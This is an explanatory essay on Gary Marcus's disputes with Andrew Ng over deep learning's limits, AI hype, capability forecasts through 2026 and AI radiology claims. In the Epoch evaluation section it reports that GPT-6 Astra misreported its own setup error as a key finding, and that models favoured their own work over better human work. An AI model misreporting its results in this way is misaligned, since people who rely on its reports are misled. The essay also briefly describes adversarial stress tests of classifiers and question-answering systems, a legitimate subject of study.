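# Gary Marcus's criticisms of Andrew Ng on deep learning and AI policy

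## Ng's optimism about AI and Marcus's charge of hype

Andrew Ng (born 1976) is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur, and one of the best-known advocates of deep learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and one of the method's best-known critics. In *Deep Learning*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, Marcus (2018) wrote that Ng had promised "a degree of imminent automation that is out of step with reality". He wrote about Ng again in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. The dispute concerns how much deep learning can do, how soon, and what happens to the field when its leading figures exaggerate. Since 2023 they have also disagreed about whether and how governments should regulate AI.

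Ng joined the Stanford faculty in 2002. In 2011 he founded Google Brain, a research project that trained a neural network on 16,000 processor cores. The network learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos without being told what a cat was. The same year, more than 100,000 people signed up for an online version of his machine-learning class, and in 2012 he and his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller founded the course company Coursera. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, where he led an AI group of about 1,300 people, according to *Andrew Ng*, MIT CSAIL's notice for a talk he gave there. He then started DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI online, and the AI Fund, which backs new AI companies and opened with $175 million.

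Marcus studied how children learn language before he turned to AI. He wrote his doctorate at MIT, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, on how people learn rules and exceptions in language, and his early research was on why children say "breaked" and "goed". He taught psychology and neural science at New York University, where he is now professor emeritus. In his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks alone could not explain human thought, and that thought also needs something like the symbols and variables of algebra. Uber bought his machine-learning startup, Geometric Intelligence, in December 2016, and he ran Uber's AI work until the following March. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, a book on how to build AI that people can trust.

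### How deep learning works

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to turn inputs into outputs, using examples. To learn to recognize handwritten digits, for instance, a network trains on images labeled with the correct digit. The network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections with adjustable strengths. At first its answers are close to random. After each batch of examples, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and the training program slightly adjusts every strength in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network usually gives the right label, including for new images that resemble the old ones.

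Ng explained the layers using house prices in a January 2017 talk at Stanford's business school (The Singju Post published a transcript). A small network might take in a house's size, number of bedrooms, zip code and neighbourhood wealth. One unit could combine size and bedrooms to estimate the size of family that would fit. Others could estimate school quality and whether residents can walk to the shops, and a last unit would turn the three estimates into a price. In practice, engineers don't have to choose these intermediate quantities, because the network learns useful ones when trained on enough houses with known prices.

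Marcus describes the mechanism much as Ng does, as a "mapping" from inputs to outputs, and he agrees that it works very well when data are plentiful and new cases look like old ones. The two disagree about how much of the world such mappings cover.

### The electricity argument

Ng called the Stanford talk "AI is the new electricity". He said that electric power changed transport, manufacturing, farming and health care about a century ago, and that AI could now do the same. His argument does not depend on machines becoming clever. In The Singju Post's transcript, Ng calls AI "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence and says that nearly all its economic value comes from one simple operation, going from an input A to a response B.

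His case rests on how many jobs contain that operation. Software can judge whether an email is spam, transcribe an audio clip, or use facts about a user and an advertisement to estimate the chance of a click. Ng thought this last use was possibly the most lucrative application of AI at the time. Baidu was already using such systems to approve consumer loans and route food couriers. Engineers can also combine small mappings into large products. In a self-driving car, one component estimates the position of other cars, another estimates the position of pedestrians, and a third predicts where each will be in a few seconds.

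Ng thought the moment had come because large neural networks kept improving with more data, long after older learning algorithms had levelled off, and graphics chips had at last made large networks affordable. A good product would then attract users, who would generate data that improved it further. None of this required another scientific breakthrough, so Ng expected AI to avoid another of its past slumps. He said the field had been through perhaps two winters and had now reached "eternal spring", as silicon chips had before it.

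That argument is strong because electricity didn't have to think to be useful, so it holds up under almost any disappointment about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human flexibility across unfamiliar problems. Ng later extended the idea to generative AI, which produces text and images. He told VentureBeat that it was a general-purpose technology and very similar to supervised learning, the technical name for training on pairs of A and B. The two are similar because a language model learns by taking a stretch of text as A and predicting the next piece of it as B.

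The timetable is the weaker part of Ng's comparison of AI with electricity. He told the Stanford audience that he had trouble naming a major industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years", and his best candidate was hairdressing. The comparison is hard to test without a date, but adding one makes it a forecast.

### Overpromising and the AI winter

Marcus is on record objecting to Ng's specific forecasts and to hype in general, but not to Ng's comparison of AI to electricity. In 2018 he criticized the one-second rule, Ng's 2016 claim that AI can probably automate, now or soon, a mental task that takes a typical person under a second. Marcus thought the rule misdescribed the technology. He also thought it was dangerous for the field, a concern he develops in his argument about AI winters.

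An AI winter is a collapse of funding and interest in AI after promises are not met. Marcus pointed to the 1970s, when the field suffered badly after the British Lighthill report of 1973 judged AI too brittle, narrow and superficial for practical use. He granted that AI had vastly more practical applications in 2018. But he wrote that promises like Ng's again risked dashing expectations, and that executives investing heavily in AI might be disappointed, especially because machines still understood language so poorly. If driverless cars also proved unsafe, or never became fully autonomous, "the whole field of AI could be in for a sharp downturn".

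Marcus's larger fear in the same paper, which gets less attention, was that researchers might put so much effort into what deep learning does easily that they would neglect riskier but more promising ideas. He wanted them to keep using deep learning as one tool among several, combined with older methods that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

In the 2019 essay, Marcus explained why hype persists even though it may hurt everyone. He compared it to the tragedy of the commons, in which each fisherman gains by catching more until the stock collapses. A researcher who lets an exaggerated story stand gets publicity, which can bring funding and even a higher salary. The whole field, including careful researchers, suffers later when governments and investors decide they were misled.

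Marcus's examples in The Gradient were recent. *The Economist* had printed an interview with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and described the answers as unedited, but a journalist had picked each from five candidates. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the interview on Twitter and then corrected himself, but people shared his original tweet about 75 times as often as the correction. OpenAI had also publicised a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. Many viewers concluded that the neural network had worked out the solution, but a conventional algorithm from 1992 chose the moves and the network only handled the cube. With fully scrambled cubes, the hand succeeded at best 20% of the time.

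These cases show that exaggeration was common and that corrections spread poorly, but not that exaggeration causes AI winters. Marcus's evidence for that link was little more than the precedent of the 1970s and a list of warning signs. Facebook launched a general-purpose assistant, M, in 2015 and had cancelled it by 2018. IBM's Watson disappointed the hospitals that tried it for diagnosis. Facebook's chief executive told Congress in 2018 that AI would deal with fake news in five to ten years, but a year later its technology chief would not promise much progress soon. Driverless cars were late. Marcus wrote that a delay of a year or two would do no harm, but that the risk of a winter would grow with every further deadline missed.

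Ng had also complained that money rewarded hype about AI, but he meant exaggerated warnings rather than the exaggerated promises Marcus criticized. In the 2017 talk, he described a loop in which fear of "evil AI" draws money into research against it, and the research produces more fear. He said a small group of people had a clear financial incentive to keep this going.

### Investment since 2019, and the question of a bubble

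No AI winter had come by December 2026. *Andrew Ng* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017), a summary of the electricity talk, quoted a forecast from the research firm IDC that AI would help bring in over $47 billion of revenue worldwide in 2020. Eight years later, in *Understanding the AI Bubble*, a letter in his newsletter, Ng (2025) discussed a $1.4 trillion infrastructure plan at OpenAI alone. Revenue and planned spending aren't directly comparable, but the industry had clearly grown.

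Marcus warned of the risk of an AI winter but did not predict one, so its absence does not refute him outright. It does count against his view that failed promises could turn investors away from the whole field. Several of the promises on his list failed, but investment continued because investors did not treat AI as a single promise. For example, chatbots had embarrassed Facebook and were the first of his warning signs in 2019. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatbots became the main reason to invest. Goodwill toward the field was evidently greater than he feared, or easier to restore.

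Ng's claim of an "eternal spring" for AI has held up better than his timetable. In the 2025 letter he wrote of AI's "low penetration" and said that many programmers were still using older generations of coding tools or had no agentic ones. Almost nine years earlier, he had told the Stanford audience that he could hardly name an industry AI would leave untouched within several years. Electrification was also slow, so his comparison of AI to electricity may still hold, but his estimate of "several years" was too short.

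Ng divided the AI industry into three parts when assessing whether the boom is a bubble. He saw too little investment in applications, the products that companies build on top of AI models, which is where his AI Fund invests. He thought that inference, the computing needed to run finished models, still needed a lot of investment because suppliers were struggling to meet demand. If they overbuilt, they might lose money, but somebody would use the capacity. Training new models looked riskiest to him. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and each year it costs less to train a model to a given level of ability, so a company that spends billions on training may not earn them back. He was still "cautiously optimistic" about training, but he worried that a collapse in one part of the industry might scare investors away from all of it.

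Two months later, Ng (2026) went further in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, writing that "unrealistic hype" was one of the few things that could stop AI's momentum, since it could create an investment bubble and then a collapse of interest. He recalled that inflated expectations had caused the earlier AI winters. Marcus had made nearly the same argument eight years earlier, with Ng as his example. They still differ over who is to blame. Ng's letter is about businesses that announce AGI within a few quarters, and he does not revisit his own forecasts.

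In this period, Marcus doubted the technology behind the investment. In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote in *The New York Times* that more data improves large language models "only to a degree" and that even much larger ones do not fully understand the concepts they handle. If he is right, the money most at risk is what companies spend on ever larger models in the hope of general intelligence. Ng also ranks that part of the industry as the riskiest.

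Markets did fall in the autumn of 2026. In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, Thompson (2026) reported on November 17 that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost nearly 40% of its market value since October and that an index of chip companies had fallen as far. Thompson's answer to the title question was no. The article was about the economic fallout from a scandal at Nvidia and the resignation of Huang, its chief executive. Marcus had described a different trigger, in which the public discovers that AI cannot do what its makers promised.

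### How far off is AGI?

Ng is optimistic about AI but doubts that AGI is near. He told *Fast Company* in February 2026 that AI matching human intelligence was "many decades away", according to *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (PYMNTS, 2026). He meant AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. His estimate is later than most specialists'. PYMNTS also cited a survey in which AI experts put the chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Elon Musk had said in January that AGI would arrive within the year.

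Much of that spread comes from the definition, and Ng's January letter proposed a way to fix it. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work for a subject, which may be a computer or a skilled professional. The subject gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The judge might, for instance, train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the skilled human. The judge keeps the task secret beforehand, because developers tend to tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see. Ng said it would be good if every system failed, since that would deflate the hype. His test is easier to meet than his own definition, though, because it covers only work done at a computer and excludes physical tasks such as driving a truck.

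Eight months later Huang, then still running Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, contrasted his claim with the bond market's lack of reaction and explained why the market had not reacted. Economists expect real interest rates to rise if explosive growth is coming, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The lack of reaction is evidence of what investors believe, though they may be wrong.

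Marcus has long mocked how AGI always seems to be the same number of years away. In 2019 he wrote in The Gradient that it still seemed a couple of decades away, sixty years after the first optimistic projections. His 2025 *New York Times* essay was headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking".

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the result. Few PhD theses contain anything comparable, so one of Ng's two examples of what AGI should be able to do looks much nearer than "many decades" away, even if the rest of his definition remains unmet. Marcus, who had written in 2018 that AI's greatest contributions should come in fields like automated scientific discovery, promoted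 posts by a commentator who wrongly claimed to have refuted the proof. Mathematicians replied that the supposed errors were harmless tautologies, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised Marcus for spreading a "crackpot claim".

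## Whether AI can do what a person does in a second

The forecast that Marcus attacked in 2018 appeared in Ng's November 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, "What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now". Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, "either now or in the near future", any mental task that takes a typical person under a second. He repeated the claim in almost the same words in *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 talk at MIT's EmTech conference.

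The operation Ng described at Stanford, going from an input A to a response B, helps explain the rule. A person can glance at a photograph and name what is in it, and a network can learn to do the same. But the network needs many examples of A paired with the right B, so the rule can hold only where someone can supply them.

Ng claimed that tasks people do quickly were within reach of AI. He didn't claim that slower tasks were beyond it, so software that beats a Go champion doesn't confirm his rule. To refute the rule, a critic would need to find quick tasks that AI keeps failing.

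### Marcus's counterexamples

Marcus offered several counterexamples in 2018. He wrote that people comprehend the world and understand sentences in a second, but machines could not reliably do either. Researchers had 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle, and a captioning system had described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator. He added that no healthy person would ever make such mistakes.

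The turtle's makers designed it to fool the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifier would misjudge an ordinary turtle. But it suggests that the classifier relied on visual details that people ignore.

A year later, in an essay for The Gradient, Marcus partly accepted Ng's rule. He called it "prophetic" for closed problems such as board games, where a program can generate huge amounts of data by simulation, but incorrect "thus far" for open-ended problems such as conversation, which nobody can fully simulate. The concession was generous, since the rule never really covered board games, in which a Go champion may think for minutes over a single move.

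Ng sorted tasks by how long a person needs to do them, but by then Marcus was sorting them by how well the available examples cover the cases that will come up. Even the champion Go program AlphaGo failed this test in one respect. It played superbly on the standard 19-by-19 board, but its makers would have had to retrain it for a rectangular one.

### Why networks fail outside their training data

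Marcus traced these failures to a weakness he had found in 1997, when he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. Each network had one input unit and one output unit per digit. He trained the networks only on even numbers. In tests, they correctly copied even numbers, including some that were not in the training data, but failed on every odd number. For example, they returned 14 when given 15.

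The binary digits show why. With four digits, standing for 8, 4, 2 and 1, the number 12 is 1100 and 6 is 0110. Each of the first three digits was 1 in some training examples and 0 in others, so the network learned to copy them. The last digit was always 0 because the training numbers were all even. Once the last output unit stayed off for every input, it made no errors, so back-propagation did not change it. The network also could not learn anything from the last input unit, because back-propagation adjusts a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it starts from, and that unit was always off.

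Then came 15, which is 1111. The network copied the first three digits and left the last output unit off, giving 1110, or 14.

The training examples didn't rule this answer out. "Copy the number" fits every even number, but so does "copy the first three digits and write 0". People settle on the first rule without noticing the second. Marcus added units and layers, but neither helped. He contrasted the networks with seven-month-old babies, who in another of his experiments learned an abstract pattern in two minutes and recognized it in entirely new words.

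A conventional program can do the task easily. The instruction *y = x* copies 15 as easily as 12, because *x* stands for any number. This is the core of Marcus's case for combining deep learning with older, symbolic methods. Deep learning would handle perception, and the symbolic methods would handle inference and abstraction.

Marcus acknowledged that the networks of 1997 were tiny, so he needed evidence that larger ones had the same weakness. He found some in a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on software that answered questions about short passages. One system had correctly identified John Elway as the winning quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a distracting sentence about a fictional quarterback, Jeff Dean, in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Additions of this kind, which a reader who understood the passage would hardly have noticed, cut mean accuracy across sixteen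 models from 75% to 36%.

Marcus also cited a DeepMind program that played the brick-breaking game Breakout. It failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Both cases involve distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it is used on. Marcus concluded in 2018 that deep learning had no general solution to this problem.

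### The evidence from 2026

Marcus's main counterexample in 2019 was conversation, but it stopped being one within a few years. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on spoken dialogue systems, recalls promising in the 1990s that natural conversation with machines was "a few years away". In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) writes that meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. ChatGPT appeared six years after Ng's article, which is a fair reading of "the near future". Marcus was right that the available data would decide the matter and that nobody could simulate conversation, but language models could learn from the enormous amount that people had already written.

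AI's results in mathematics are even further from his description. In November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. Andrew Wiles had first proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month is better evidence of originality. Marcus had listed inference among deep learning's weaknesses in 2018, but both proofs required long chains of inference in which one false step would have ruined the result.

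Models also cope much better with unfamiliar situations than the Breakout program, which couldn't handle a paddle at a different height. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in unfamiliar environments and makes it work out what to do. Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

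The best-known measure of AI performance on longer tasks judges how hard a task is for a machine by how long it takes a person, much as Ng did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the AI testing organization METR, proposed this measure, called the "50% time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

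The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That is nearly 100,000 times Ng's one second, but a model with a 27-hour horizon by definition fails about half of the tasks of that length.

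The figure is also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated rate of improvement barely changed, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In software work, the time a task takes people is a reasonable guide to how difficult it is for AI, with one large exception. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Ng's use of human time to judge what AI can do was therefore sounder than Marcus allowed, at least when the tasks are of one kind.

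The time a person needs for a task is a less reliable guide to whether AI can do it when the tasks are of different kinds. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers.

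Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded the models against the standard they would apply to an employee, and the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

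The chart is a better test of the one-second rule than any proof, because most people can see at a glance when a chart is too crowded.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. However, one small organization set these demanding standards for its own purposes, and two of the models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

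The AI companies' own records support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but such tasks would have to explain a very large gap.

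### Marcus's reply, and the case for symbols

Marcus now bases his case on reliability. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he wrote that the trouble with current machines is that they are "too unreliable", not that they are "too smart". He granted that language models are "often spectacularly correct", but said they are also unpredictably and "bafflingly wrong". He thought this was as true in September 2026 as when ChatGPT came out. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he allowed that models might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the money.

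He is right that the problem persists, but he understates the improvement. Models have become more reliable as well as more capable, at least on work that can be checked. In early 2025, earlier models failed half the time on one-hour tasks. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks will complete far more than half of those one-hour tasks.

His remedy is to make AI deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. He points to search engines, recommendation engines and route planners, none of which has unexpectedly hacked a website. But a route planner has no means of hacking one. Determinism also does not make a system correct. The copying networks of 1997 were deterministic once trained, and they would have answered 14 every time they were given 15.

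Marcus argues more convincingly that recent gains came from adding symbolic tools to language models. The proof checker Lean is one such tool. It applies fixed logical rules to every step of a proof, regardless of how plausible the proof sounds. Automatic checkers also help in training by identifying which of the model's attempts succeeded.

In 2018 Marcus wanted symbolic systems to supply the inference he thought networks lacked. In the recent proofs, however, the language model did the inferring and the symbolic program checked it. This supports his view that networks need help from symbolic systems, but it counts heavily against his view that networks can't do inference.

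### Which of the 2018 limits have fallen

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in 2018, and in fairness to him, nine of the ten headings included the words "thus far".

| Limit in 2018 | Marcus's illustration | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | People learn the made-up word "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | Partly fallen: training still takes vast data, but a trained model can use a new word from its definition |
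| Transfers poorly to new situations | The Breakout program and the moved paddle | Largely fallen |
| Handles nested structure badly | Sentences with clauses inside clauses | Fallen |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" against "John promised to leave Mary" | Largely fallen |
| Is opaque | Developers see millions of numbers without readable labels | Stands |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | How to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes | Largely fallen |
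| Confuses correlation with cause | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Partly stands: GPT-6 Astra mistook its own setup error for a finding |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Unsettled |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | A network took yellow and black stripes for a school bus | Stands |
| Is hard to engineer with | Engineers can't guarantee how a system will handle new data | Stands |

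Most of the limits that deep learning has overcome concern what a network can do, while the remaining ones concern whether people can explain, predict or guarantee its behavior. Marcus was most wrong about common sense. He had asked whether a pin stuck in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and wrote that deep learning had "little to offer such problems", but chatbots now routinely answer questions like that.

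Whether Ng's rule was right depends on what "automate" means. If it means only that AI can do the task, the rule has held up well, and the sentences and conversations that Marcus offered as counterexamples now support it. But a company that automates a task usually expects to stop watching it. Epoch's testers regarded a score of 65% as a failure by that standard, because a person still had to find and fix the mistakes.

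Reliability matters especially for quick tasks because they tend to come in large numbers. Software that makes one decision a second and is right 99% of the time will make 288 mistakes in an eight-hour day. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison considers both error rates and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

How hard it is to catch a mistake also matters. A model that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is very useful if Lean can reject the other ninety-nine. No program can yet do the same for a research plan, and an expert may need hours to find the flaw. Basic charts are between the two in how hard they are to check. Hong and colleagues dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

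## Whether AI reads X-rays better than radiologists

Radiology should suit deep learning well because its inputs are digital images, its outputs are diagnoses, and hospitals have large archives of both. Even Marcus described radiology in The Gradient as "largely about perception rather than inference". On November 15, 2017, Ng asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs and announced that his Stanford group "can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists" (tweet reproduced in BigDATAwire, 2017).

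Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had already gone much further in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Ng never gave that advice. In December 2017, a doctor three years into radiology training asked Ng whether to quit. Ng posted the question without the doctor's name and asked other AI researchers what they would say, according to Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017).

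### CheXNet and the four radiologists

The Stanford program, CheXNet, is a 121-layer neural network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on 98,637 images from a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Software had labeled the images by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' written reports.

The test set had 420 other images, and four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience each labeled all of them. The team scored each radiologist against the majority view of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority view of every group of three. The test therefore measured agreement with radiologists, who might all be wrong about whether a patient had pneumonia.

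The team compared sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that a reader catches, and specificity, the share of other images that the reader correctly clears. Each radiologist had one value for each measure, while CheXNet had a curve of values because the team could vary the probability threshold for counting an image as pneumonia. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. All four radiologists fell below the curve, so for each one, some threshold would have let CheXNet catch more cases with no more false alarms. The area under the curve was 0.828, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. An early version of the paper gave no margin of error for that figure.

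Eric Topol, a physician who directed the Scripps Translational Science Institute, objected that CheXNet had "at best, matched 4 academic radiologists" and had barely outperformed one of them. He asked whether four people could represent the profession. Ng's tweet was about radiologists in general, so his team needed to test many more of them, including some from outside a leading university hospital. Testing the same four on more images would only have measured their performance more precisely.

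The test also withheld information that radiologists normally use. The team acknowledged that neither the radiologists nor the model saw the patient's history, earlier scans or a side view, which is needed for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses. CheXNet could not have used a patient's history, so leaving it out handicapped only the doctors. Like Ng, Kubota (2017) played down such limits, writing in the university's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, that the algorithm outdid "expert radiologists working alone".

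### MURA and the charge of a habit

In May 2018 Ng announced a more modest result. His group had collected 40,561 Stanford Hospital X-rays of fingers, wrists, shoulders and other parts of the arm, and had trained a 169-layer network to sort them into normal and abnormal. *MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of the network on 207 studies, each consisting of all the images from one examination. Six Stanford radiologists labeled the studies. The team took the majority vote of three of them, chosen at random, as the correct answer and compared the network with the other three.

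The scores are values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Body part | Network | Lowest radiologist | Highest radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Wrist | 0.931 | 0.791 | 0.931 |
| Hand | 0.851 | 0.661 | 0.927 |
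| Elbow | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.850 |
| Forearm | 0.737 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| Upper arm | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.933 |
| Shoulder | 0.729 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
| Overall | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.778 |

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.700 to 0.710 for the network's overall score, which is far too narrow for 207 studies. The network agreed with the panel about 85% of the time, and chance agreement would be about 50%. The standard error is therefore √(0.85 × 0.15 / 207) / 0.5, or roughly 0.05, so the interval should run from about 0.61 to 0.80. All three radiologists' overall scores fall within that range. The scores for single body parts are even less certain, because each is based on only about 30 studies. The test was too small to show that the network matched the best radiologist on wrists, and hardly large enough to show that it was worse overall.

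The task was also cruder than a real diagnosis. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) points out that the MURA paper did not specify what counted as abnormal. When the team checked 100 abnormal studies, 48 showed hardware such as metal plates and screws.

Ng tweeted, nearly quoting the paper's abstract, that the network was comparable to the best radiologist on fingers and wrists, but worse on elbows, forearms, hands, upper arms and shoulders. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech, contrasted this with the triumphant CheXNet tweet in a thread that drew more than 1,500 likes. According to Synced's *Andrew Ng, Lior Pachter & Gary Marcus Twitter Joust on AI Radiology*, Marcus then joined in, writing that overhyping was "perhaps getting to be a habit for Andrew Ng" in radiology, cars and AI generally.

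That charge fits the MURA tweet poorly, since Ng had listed five body parts on which his own network did worse. The two tweets also don't contradict each other, because a network can be good at detecting pneumonia but mediocre at reading elbow X-rays. Marcus's complaint fits the CheXNet tweet much better, because Ng presented a close result against four colleagues as "breaking news" about the whole profession.

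### From the test set to the hospital

Beating doctors on a test set, working in other hospitals and replacing radiologists are separate achievements, and each needs its own evidence. Ng claimed only that CheXNet had beaten radiologists at diagnosing pneumonia. He asked about their jobs without giving an answer, but a reader who saw "breaking news" right after the question could easily assume the answer was yes. He did not mention other hospitals, but few people would guess from "can now diagnose" that the evidence was a single test of 420 images.

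Marcus and Max Little, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Birmingham, explained in a 2019 article for the medical news site STAT how a network that works at one hospital can fail at another. They described a hospital with a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one. Staff use the portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, so its images show disease more often. A network can easily detect which machine took an image, and it may learn to treat the portable machine as a sign of illness. That shortcut would fail in a hospital that uses only portable machines. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Long-promised AI revolution’ in healthcare delayed by shortcomings* (2019) reprinted another of their examples, in which dermatologists put a ruler beside a mark on the skin only when they suspect cancer, so the network learns to look for rulers.

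Marcus and Little also argued that radiologists do more than classify images. Pneumonia can look like cancer on an X-ray, and a radiologist may need the patient's temperature, age, smoking history or blood tests to tell them apart.

In a keynote address to radiologists that May, Ng had already conceded much of the technical point. According to AuntMinnie's *Ng details key steps for the adoption of AI in radiology* (2019), he said that models that work in a published paper frequently fail in practice, and showed that glare on an image made his team's own X-ray program perform worse. He added that AI performed poorly on rare diseases because a textbook might contain only ten images of one. He also restated the one-second rule more cautiously, calling a task that takes a second of thought "a candidate for AI automation". He thought radiologists "will be fine" if they were willing to shift to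 somewhat different tasks.

Two years later, Ng said more bluntly in Stanford HAI's *Health Care's AI Future* (2021) that a model moved to a new hospital would get significantly worse, and he included his own recent models. In an interview quoted by Quartz, he said that "deploying a system takes more than doing well on a test set". He gave the example of an older hospital down the street from Stanford, where the model performs worse because the machine is older and the technician takes the images slightly differently. Any human radiologist, he said, could go there and do fine.

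Marcus had been describing this weakness outside the training data for years, and later evidence supports both men. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Developers often don't check for this, and of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

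They still disagreed about the remedy. Ng asked hospitals to share more data and engineers to find ways of learning from few images. Marcus and Little thought more data alone was unlikely to be enough, and wanted systems with some knowledge of biology and of the world, including what a pen mark on the skin is. Until such systems exist, they wrote, radiologists should use deep learning as a closely monitored tool.

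### Trials with real patients

The best evidence on such a tool comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

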